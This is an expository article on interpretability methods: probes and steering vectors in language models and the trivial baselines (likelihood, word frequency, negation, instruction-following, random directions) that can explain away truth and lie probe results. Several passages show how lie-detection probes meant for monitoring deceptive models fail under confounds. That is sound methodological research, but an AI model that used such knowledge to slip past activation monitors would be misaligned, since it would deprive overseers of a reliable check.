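# Trivial baselines that can explain away steering and probing results in language models

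## Probes, steering vectors and the controls they need

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, which interpretability researchers study to find out what the network has learned. One of their tools is the probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true. Another is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the model's own while it runs to change what it writes. With these tools, researchers have reported internal "directions" for truth, deception, refusal and the awareness of being tested, and some hope to use such directions to monitor or correct models.

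A high probe score or a visible change under steering can have a trivial explanation. A probe for deception may have picked up a word that appears in all the deceptive examples, and a steering vector may have disturbed the model as any vector of that size would. How much a result supports a more interesting claim depends on which trivial explanations the researchers tested, and judging that requires knowing how the tools work.

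### From tokens to activations and back

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts: an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the running vector and leave the old contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

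$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at that layer for that token. The running total, which every layer reads and adds to, goes by the name of the residual stream.

After the last layer the model turns the final activation into one score per token in its vocabulary:

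$$\text{scores} = W_U\, h_{\text{final}}.$$

Each row of the output matrix $W_U$ is one token's unembedding direction. The further the final activation points along the row for "Paris", the more likely "Paris" is to come next. Researchers can also use the logit lens, which means multiplying an activation from an earlier layer, or a steering vector, by the same matrix to see which tokens score highest. The method is quick and often suggestive, but Barez and colleagues warn that middle layers may arrange information in a format that the output matrix does not fit, and that a high-scoring token may play no part in the model's computation.

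### Reading a direction and pushing along it

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with labels (say, true and false statements), runs the model on them, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fits a classifier. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a constant and $g$ turns the result into a probability. The model itself stays fixed. Only $w$ and $b$ change, until the predictions match the labels as well as they can.

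There is an even simpler recipe, the difference in means. It takes the average activation on one set of prompts and subtracts the average on a contrasting set:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{first set}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{second set}).$$

The result can serve as a probe, by measuring how far a new activation extends along $v$, or as a steering vector. To steer, one adds it at some layer while the model runs, with a number $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

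$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

To remove a direction, one subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it, an operation known as directional ablation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

Probing and steering support different claims. A successful probe shows that one can decode a property from the model's activations, but the model may never use that information. If steering along a direction changes behaviour, the direction has some causal influence, though the effect may come through a pathway that has little to do with the concept the direction is named after.

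Probing studies mostly report their results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a lie probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the probe tends to rank the cases in reverse. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe with an AUROC of 1 can still flag every honest answer as a lie if the threshold is set too low.

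### Competing on performance, competing as an explanation

The word "baseline" has two senses in this literature, one of which is a competing method for the same task. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. The model is steered toward the concept while it responds to an ordinary instruction, and another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, compared with 0.543 for a trained steering direction called ReFT-r1 and 0.239 for the difference in means.

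Later work has softened that result a little. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) retested sparse autoencoders, which had done poorly in the original comparison. These networks break activations up into thousands of candidate features. Jørgensen and Hansen picked features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The results came close to LoRA, a light form of finetuning, but still fell short of prompting. They also point out that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting is still the baseline to beat, and the experiments in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always include it.

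Comparing a steering vector with a prompt doesn't establish what the vector represents. A vector could steer less effectively than a prompt and still be the model's internal variable for baseball, or it could steer better than every prompt by making the word "baseball" more likely. For claims about truth or deception, the baseline that matters is the second kind, a simpler explanation that would produce the same results even if the claimed concept had nothing to do with them.

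AxBench also includes a trivial baseline in a separate task, detecting whether a text contains the concept. The difference in means reached an AUROC of 0.942, while a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and has no access to the model, reached 0.914. The probe did slightly better, but vocabulary alone would have been enough for most of its success.

### The rival explanations

Steering adds a vector in the middle of a model's computation, and any large enough vector will change the output somehow. The answer may get vaguer, lose its format or flip from no to yes. A random-direction control tests whether the vector's size explains the effect. If it does, a randomly drawn vector of the same length should do about as well. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), for example, tested a vector meant to make Gemma-2-9B-IT explain things by analogy. Random vectors of the same length left the study's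 overall score at about 3.22 across the whole range of strengths, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

This result is clean, but it rules out only one alternative explanation. A vector that promoted phrases like "think of it as" would have beaten the random vectors just as easily. The control also needs more than one or two random vectors, because the steering vector's effect should be compared with the full range of effects that random vectors produce. A random direction may also be too weak a control, for geometric reasons that come up again with steering toward truthful answers. A stricter control is the label-shuffled direction, which a researcher builds by the same method from the same data after randomly swapping the labels, so that it keeps the peculiarities of the data and loses only the concept.

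Word promotion is a rival with a mechanism one can write down. Because the layers add to the residual stream, part of any steering vector travels straight through to the output, where it changes the score of a token with unembedding direction $u$ by roughly $\alpha\, (u \cdot v)$. (The model also rescales the stream before the output, which is why this is only rough.) If that is all the vector does, then it should work where the favoured words happen to be the right answer and do little where the same concept calls for different words. A more direct test splits the vector in two:

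$$v = v_{\parallel} + v_{\perp}, \qquad v_{\parallel} = \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u.$$

To run this control, split the steering vector into a part that points along the token's output direction and a part that has no direct effect on that token's score, then steer with each part alone. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports this test on vectors that switch a model from calling one software tool to calling another. It also reports that these vectors aligned more closely than random vectors with the difference between the two tools' first-token output directions. The paper repeats the alignment check with complete names because some tools, such as get_weather and get_news, begin with the same token. Even if steering with the second part alone fully succeeds, some doubt remains, because later layers can convert that part into a push toward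 the same token.

Likelihood is the most serious alternative explanation for the accuracy of truth probes. Language models are trained to predict text, so their activations are bound to carry information about how common or expected a wording is, and true statements are often more expected than false ones. "The capital of France is Paris," for example, is both true and unsurprising. A probe that detected likelihood instead of truth would do well on such data, but it would give high scores to popular misconceptions and low scores to obscure facts. One can test for this by collecting statements that are false but likely or true but unlikely.

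Topic and format are confounds that come from how the dataset was assembled. If the positive and negative examples come from different sources, they may differ in subject, length, punctuation or style, and any of these differences will separate them. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), simple factual probes often overfit to narrow topics such as geography. For its probe on harmful intent, that study wrote the prompts in pairs with the same topic on both sides, so that subject matter could not reveal the label. Format and individual words need to be controlled too. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists three standard checks for a probe that may be reading vocabulary: holding out every example that contains a given word, such as "betray", and testing on those; paraphrasing the test items; and constructing examples in which a surface feature such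 as sentence length no longer correlates with the label. The paper runs none of the three, on the grounds that another of its results covers two of them, and leaves paraphrasing to future work.

A probe may also be detecting something that anyone could tell from reading the text, since the model computes its activations from that text. If so, a text-only baseline, such as a word counter or another language model that reads the transcript, should do as well as the probe. If the baseline does match the probe, the model may still represent deception internally, but the probe's score is not evidence that it does. Nor has the probe yet been shown to be useful as a monitor, because its purpose is to catch deception that the transcript doesn't reveal.

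### A lie probe that reads the instruction

A probe can score perfectly and still fail badly, as a hypothetical example shows. A researcher collects two groups of transcripts. In the dishonest group, the prompt tells the model to lie, and it does. In the honest group, the prompt contains no such instruction, and the model tells the truth. Only two numbers in the activation matter. The first averages 1 when the model lies and 0 when it doesn't. The second averages 10 when the prompt contains the instruction and 0 when it doesn't. Across transcripts, each number varies independently around these averages, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

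The difference in means is then (1, 10), so the probe's score is the first number plus ten times the second. Lies score 101 on average and honest answers score 0, while the spread within each group is about 10 (the square root of 1² + 10²). The groups almost never overlap, so the AUROC is 1.00.

Now the researcher puts the instruction into every prompt and sorts the transcripts by whether the model obeyed it. Lies still average 101, and honest answers average 100. With a gap of 1 and a spread of 10, the AUROC drops to 0.53, barely better than guessing, and a threshold halfway between the original groups flags nearly every transcript as a lie. If the researcher instead compares lies told without the instruction to honest answers given despite it, the averages are 1 and 100, and the AUROC falls to about 0.

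A probe that used only the first number would have had an AUROC of 0.76 in all three comparisons. This imaginary model therefore does carry a usable signal about lying, even though the trained probe's performance collapsed. It collapsed because the training data led the probe to rely on something else.

Real lie probes have failed in much the same way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes from several earlier papers on data that separated truth from compliance with instructions. All but one scored below chance, and the exception ranked its cases in reverse throughout. Several probes also failed on tests that separated truth from likelihood, or from what a role-play character believes, while others still worked, so a probe can pass a test for one confound and fail a test for another. The paper's own probe, trained on data designed to remove such correlations, did much better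 on the role-play tests, with an AUROC of at least 0.900 in every model and condition.

A score can depend on a nuisance attribute without this affecting its AUROC on any test set. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a two-line proof. Let $T$ be 1 when the target concept is present and 0 otherwise, and define $N$ the same way for a nuisance attribute. Compare the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $0 < \alpha < 1$. Under $s_2$, every positive case scores at least 1 and every negative case at most $\alpha$, so both scores have an AUROC of exactly 1. But $s_2$ changes whenever the nuisance changes. Detecting this requires editing the nuisance while holding the target fixed and checking whether the score changes.

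Klein tested probes on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. In one setting, the probes learned to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, using training data in which gender matched occupation 90 percent of the time. A language model then rewrote test biographies, changing only names, pronouns and other gendered words. On the smaller model, 65 probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. Changing the gender shifted their occupation scores by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between surgeon and nurse scores, depending on the probe.

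This dependence seems to come more from the training data than from any natural association. Words like "not" and "never" are more common in negative product reviews, while writing in the first person is unrelated to sentiment. Yet when Klein resampled the training reviews so that each attribute matched the sentiment equally often, the probes relied on the first person at least as heavily as on negation. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect. The figures for negation are rough, because two language models judged that between 12 and 22 percent of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text. The simpler surgeon and nurse edits also support the conclusion that probes depend on such correlations.

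### Control tasks and selectivity

The search for other explanations of a probe's accuracy goes back to work on grammar. By the late 2010s, researchers had trained probes to predict parts of speech, sentence structure and other properties from language models' representations, usually with high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether this accuracy reflected the representation or whether the probe had learned the task from its training labels.

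To find out, they gave the same probes a task that no representation could have encoded in advance. In ordinary part-of-speech tagging each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb, depending on its role there. In the control task each distinct word gets a tag at random and keeps it everywhere. If "dog" draws tag 10, then every "dog" in every sentence has tag 10. Nothing about English helps with this, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

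$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports results for probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the dominance of transformers. A linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, which uses random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of only 4.5. On a second task, predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better on random labels (93.0) than on real grammar (92.3). Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity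 on the tagging task from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

They also used an untrained network for comparison. Earlier researchers had used random representations as a baseline, reasoning that a network that has learned nothing from context can't encode anything about it.

| Representation | Linear probe accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 |
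| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

The trained second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by almost 11 in selectivity. From accuracy alone, one might conclude that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang interpret the gap in selectivity to mean that the untrained network leaves each word easy to identify, so a probe can get most tags right from the word alone, whereas a probe on the second layer can rely less on word identity and must use something the model learned.

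In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that "the representation encodes it" versus "the probe learned it" is a false dichotomy. If probing means estimating how much information a representation holds about a property, the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate. They also thought the control task was an odd standard for judging probes. It gives each word a single label, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the ideal solution is a lookup table. Favouring probes with high selectivity therefore means favouring probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising is a large part of knowing a language.

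Their alternative keeps the real task and weakens the representation. A control function $c$ strips something out of the representation $R$, such as the context around a word, and the quantity of interest is the information about the task $T$ that goes missing:

$$\text{gain} = I(T; R) - I(T; c(R)).$$

Pimentel and colleagues estimated this gain for BERT, an early transformer, over fastText, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context. For part-of-speech tags, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and less than 9 percent in those. In several others it was negative, which is impossible in theory because removing context cannot add information. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data.

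The negative figures show a weakness in the argument that Pimentel and colleagues largely concede. With a perfect probe, the question becomes trivial, because one can in principle recover the sentence from BERT's representations, which therefore hold exactly the same information. Researchers want to know how easily a simple probe can extract that information, but there was no agreed measure of this. The theorem still applies directly to probes for deception. A sufficiently powerful probe can find in the activations whatever a sufficiently powerful reader can find in the transcript, so high accuracy from a complex probe means little without a text-only baseline.

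A second objection is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity can mislead when one compares different kinds of probe. The control task is meant to measure only the probe's ability to learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed about the same. Instead, it fell from 69.58 to 45.71 percent for a multilayer probe and from 48.75 to 35.76 percent for a linear probe. Training evidently makes words easier to identify in the model's representations, which helps the probe memorise their labels. The paper's own method, which trains a prefix for the prompt instead of a separate classifier, had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model. But on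 the random model it reached only 13.14 percent accuracy on real part-of-speech tags, while always guessing the most common tag gives 12.58 percent. This suggests that it is the least able of the three to learn the task by itself.

Despite these objections, Barez and colleagues still ask probing studies to report control tasks, alongside simple probes, causal tests and repeated runs with different random seeds. Work on test-awareness extends the idea to directions that nobody trained. But a control task guards against memorising, and the lie probe in the invented example memorised nothing. A probe trained on the same transcripts with random labels will score about 50 percent on new ones, so the lie probe's selectivity will look excellent, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the instruction as well as their link to lying. *Excess Separability* (2026) examines probes for whether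 a model has already seen a benchmark's questions in training. Where a property amounts to a difference between two sets of items, the study therefore requires as controls both a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier that anyone can build from the surface differences between the sets.

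## Truth probes and the likelihood, frequency and wording of statements

Simple factual statements make it easiest to look for a direction that represents truth. "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" is clearly true, and changing one word can make it false. Researchers can also vary the likelihood, vocabulary and grammar of such statements separately from their truth, to test what else a truth probe might be detecting.

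### The case for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For five of the topics, they made true sentences from the rows of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran the sentences through OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, recorded the activations at several layers, and trained a small neural network on five topics to classify the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71 percent at the best layer of OPT and 83 percent on Llama 2. The same kind of classifier trained on BERT's representations reached 54 percent, as did prompting OPT with a few labelled examples. BERT receives the same words, so its low score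 is evidence against a crude vocabulary shortcut, though BERT is a weaker model and may not make every shortcut easy to extract.

Labels are a problem if the goal is to learn what a model knows and people don't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed a method that uses none, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and produces two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". To hide which is which, it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. It then looks for a linear probe $p$ that minimises

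$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for an answer and its opposite. The minimum keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to meet both conditions.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. CCS doesn't identify which of its two sides means "true", so the evaluation uses whichever assignment scores higher, which makes 50 percent the lowest possible score. For one model, UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy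 of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model therefore seems to encode knowledge that its answers don't reflect.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled data to argue that language models represent truth linearly. They wrote statements from fixed templates about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, and studied three Llama 2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95 percent accuracy. The probes could not have relied on the topic or vocabulary of their training sentences to do this.

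### Likelihood

Likelihood could have helped, however. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely the truth of a statement goes along with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gives it:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 |
| The same with "not" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word … means …" | 0.95 |
| The same with "not" | −0.89 |

On the Spanish sentences, likelihood matches truth almost exactly, so the probe's strong transfer from number comparisons is weak evidence about which of the two it detects. The negated sentences separate them better, because a probe that responded to likelihood would get most of them backwards. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

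Marks and Tegmark also built a direct control from 10,000 texts with no factual content. A language model wrote each text, and the last token was either the one it considered most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. A probe trained on this set can only learn likelihood. It did well on the Spanish sentences and worse than chance on sets where truth and likelihood diverge. The below-chance accuracy shows that the probe did carry likelihood over from the non-factual texts to factual sentences, so the control worked as intended. By contrast, adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on negated Spanish sentences, where a likelihood detector does worst.

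The same paper's intervention experiment provides weaker evidence against the likelihood explanation than its classification results do. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of false statements, or subtracted them from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's verdict moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently true, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The difference in means from the likelihood set scored 0.70 and 0.54. These are large effects for a direction that can't classify truth, and Marks and Tegmark call the result surprising. However, the test sentences were the affirmative Spanish ones, for which making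 a statement seem likelier is almost the same as making it seem truer. Repeating the intervention on negated sentences would separate the two effects.

Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a text predictor might represent truth separately from likelihood because truth affects what comes next. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is apt to add that people used to believe this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the idea in a one-layer transformer. Their training data grouped each statement with others of the same truth value. The network first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its error on later tokens. A representation of truth can therefore help prediction without encoding the probability of the sentence itself. However, a signal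 that helps for this reason might mark text from a reliable source rather than truth.

### Word frequency and sentence length

According to Azaria and Mitchell, the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence depends on the sentence's length and the frequency of its words. A long sentence, or one with rare words, gets a low probability whether or not it is true, and they offer this as a reason to prefer the truth probe to raw probability. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, instead summarise the finding as a correlation between the truth probes and both properties. Azaria and Mitchell's account leaves open how much the probe depends on length or frequency. Azaria and Mitchell also tried a comparison that cancels out both, by checking whether a statement is more probable after "It is true that" or after "It is false that". This method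 was 56 percent accurate.

Word frequency could also have helped a probe tell true sentences from false ones, because of how the false ones were made. Suppose that 80 percent of the elements in the table are solid, 10 percent liquid and 10 percent gas. Then 80 percent of the true sentences about an element's state end in "solid". Each false sentence takes its value from a random row, with a new draw if that value is correct, so a solid element never gets "solid" in a false sentence. Only the other 20 percent of elements can, so about 18 percent of false sentences end in "solid". Of all the sentences ending in "solid", 82 percent are true. Holding out a topic does not fully prevent this, since a rule like "common values are true" could also work for animals and companies. BERT's 56 percent on the elements suggests that the shortcut helped little in practice.

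In their city statements, Marks and Tegmark sampled each false country as often as it appears in the true statements, so that "China" would not predict that a statement was true. The activations still reflected individual words. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by whether they contained "eighty". When Marks and Tegmark read the activation at a statement's last word instead of the full stop, they sometimes found a cluster for sentences ending in "China", both true and false. Balanced sampling keeps such clusters from predicting the label but does not remove them from the activations, so a probe can still pick them up on unbalanced data.

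### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model, LLaMA-30b. On a held-out topic, scientific facts, the probes reached 81 to 83 percent accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent. Adding the affirmative versions of the test sentences and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 percent.

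A score of 37 percent means that the probe was wrong more often than right. One possible explanation is that it detected whether things belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "not", so such a probe would classify both versions as true. Marks and Tegmark saw signs of this in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the city statements and their negations separated along opposite directions. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers.

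Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a repair based on two directions instead of one. In simplified form, their account of a statement's activation is

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ tracks truth in general, while $t_P$ reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A difference in means trained on affirmative statements alone points along $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, true and false differ along $t_G - t_P$, so the gap between their scores is proportional to

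$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2.$$

If $t_P$ is the longer vector, the gap is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. A classifier built on this idea separated simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy, and Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in models from the Llama and Gemma families. It is less clear whether $t_G$ is a basic feature of the model. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader suggested that $t_G$ might be a combination of other features that might not stay correlated on new kinds of text, and the reply was that the experiments could not rule this out.

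The balance between the two directions also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions. A probe in an early layer can therefore classify the kind of statement it was trained on almost perfectly without detecting truth in general. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for 38 percent of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominated.

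### Prominent features and contrast-consistent search

Training without labels made the problem worse. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on statements paired with their negations, it reached a low loss, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. It had learned to detect "not", even though CCS subtracts each group's average activation to remove that signal.

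Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss itself permits this. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, even one unrelated to truth, the probe defined by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has zero loss. Its two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the other term is zero as well. A companion theorem shows that any existing probe can be transformed into one that has exactly the same loss but predicts an arbitrary property. Levinstein and Herrmann had also pointed out that the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation sum to 1, so checking for coherence can't pick out truth.

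These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not whether training finds them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took movie reviews that CCS could classify well by sentiment and randomly appended "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, sentiment accuracy fell to 50 percent, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and clustering, gave similar results.

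Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets don't have random fruit at the end of each prompt, so they next tried a more realistic experiment. They added a statement to each prompt that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the opinion was repeated several times in the prompt. In a subtler version, they described Alice's general position once, in the same words in every prompt. Nearly half the CCS probes learned Alice's view on items about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

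CCS also made predictions similar to those of principal component analysis, which does not use the consistency loss. This suggests that CCS picks up whatever differs most between the paired texts once the obvious "Yes" and "No" are removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that normalisation removes the most salient feature, but the next most salient one need not be knowledge. A probe trained with labels would ignore "Banana", because a random word doesn't predict the label, but it could still pick up a feature other than truth that does.

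### Unfamiliar wording and facts that take work

All these tests used clean, ordinary sentences. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording that is less like a model's training data. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated sentences, reordered them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They trained new probes on the altered sentences, so failure to transfer from the original sentences can't explain a poor score.

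Linear and nonlinear probes of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences. The scores fell steadily as perplexity rose, in all four model families and on all four datasets. The decline was steepest on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and persisted when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. They reached the same conclusions with OLMo, a model whose training data is public, when they replaced perplexity with counts of how often a sentence's word sequences occur in that data.

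Haller and colleagues altered true and false sentences alike, so unfamiliarity alone could not reveal the label. They found that the truth signal weakens when the wording is unfamiliar, which is a different problem from a probe that tracks likelihood instead of truth. The result doesn't establish why the signal weakens. A sentence full of typos may simply be harder for the model to parse, and the model's direct answers about whether a statement was true degraded faster than either probe. The weakening is still a problem for anyone who hopes to read a model's knowledge from its activations regardless of phrasing.

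Irrelevant context can also change a probe's score. Schouten and colleagues placed premises before a statement and measured how the probe's score for the statement changed. Relevant premises generally had an effect, as they should, but an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters in place of the premise often shifted the score too.

Poulis and colleagues kept the wording clean and made the facts harder to check. Their simplest statements place one city in one country. Others join two such facts, assert that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, or give sums with one to three operations. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of statement detected truth early in the network for simple facts and much later for counting and arithmetic. When the counting statements listed only two cities, the results resembled those for simple facts, presumably because the model could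 check each city separately without counting. Probes also transferred less well between tasks as the number of steps grew. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model can recall the answer.

A direction that represents truth in general should put "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" on the same side as "Paris is in France", but a direction that represents successful recall need not. Marks and Tegmark anticipated the second possibility when they listed "accurate factual recall" among the concepts that a model might represent before it represents something more abstract. The transfer they found from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary goes somewhat beyond recall, but comparing two numbers takes only one step.

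### Why some studies find transfer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that truth probes generalize better in more capable models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on single statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to question answering. Bao and colleagues infer that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because of the model rather than the probing method.

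Their criterion for success was an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar. As a control, they also ran probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, which had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 for the trained model. This shows that the probes did not construct the direction by themselves, but it doesn't distinguish truth from likelihood or association, because an untrained model has learned none of the three.

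A probe's training data matters at least as much as the model. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probe scored 82 percent on TruthfulQA but averaged 54 percent on eight other datasets, where asking the model directly scored 63 percent. Training on more than 40 datasets instead raised accuracy on entirely new tasks to about 70 percent, well above a baseline that used the probability of the answer. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for high performance.

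In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. On Llama-3.3-70B, they found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) but not to cases where the model changed its answer to please the user (AUROC about 0.55). Probes trained on all the kinds together performed well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain can miss the general direction.

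That last inference is sound, but success in joint training is weaker evidence than it may seem. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, so a single probe can combine several specialised cues, one for each domain in its training data. Such a probe would look general on those domains but fail on a new one. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on new tasks, where the result is a more modest 70 percent. When Ying and colleagues steered with the directions, the specialised ones raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general one slightly reduced performance.

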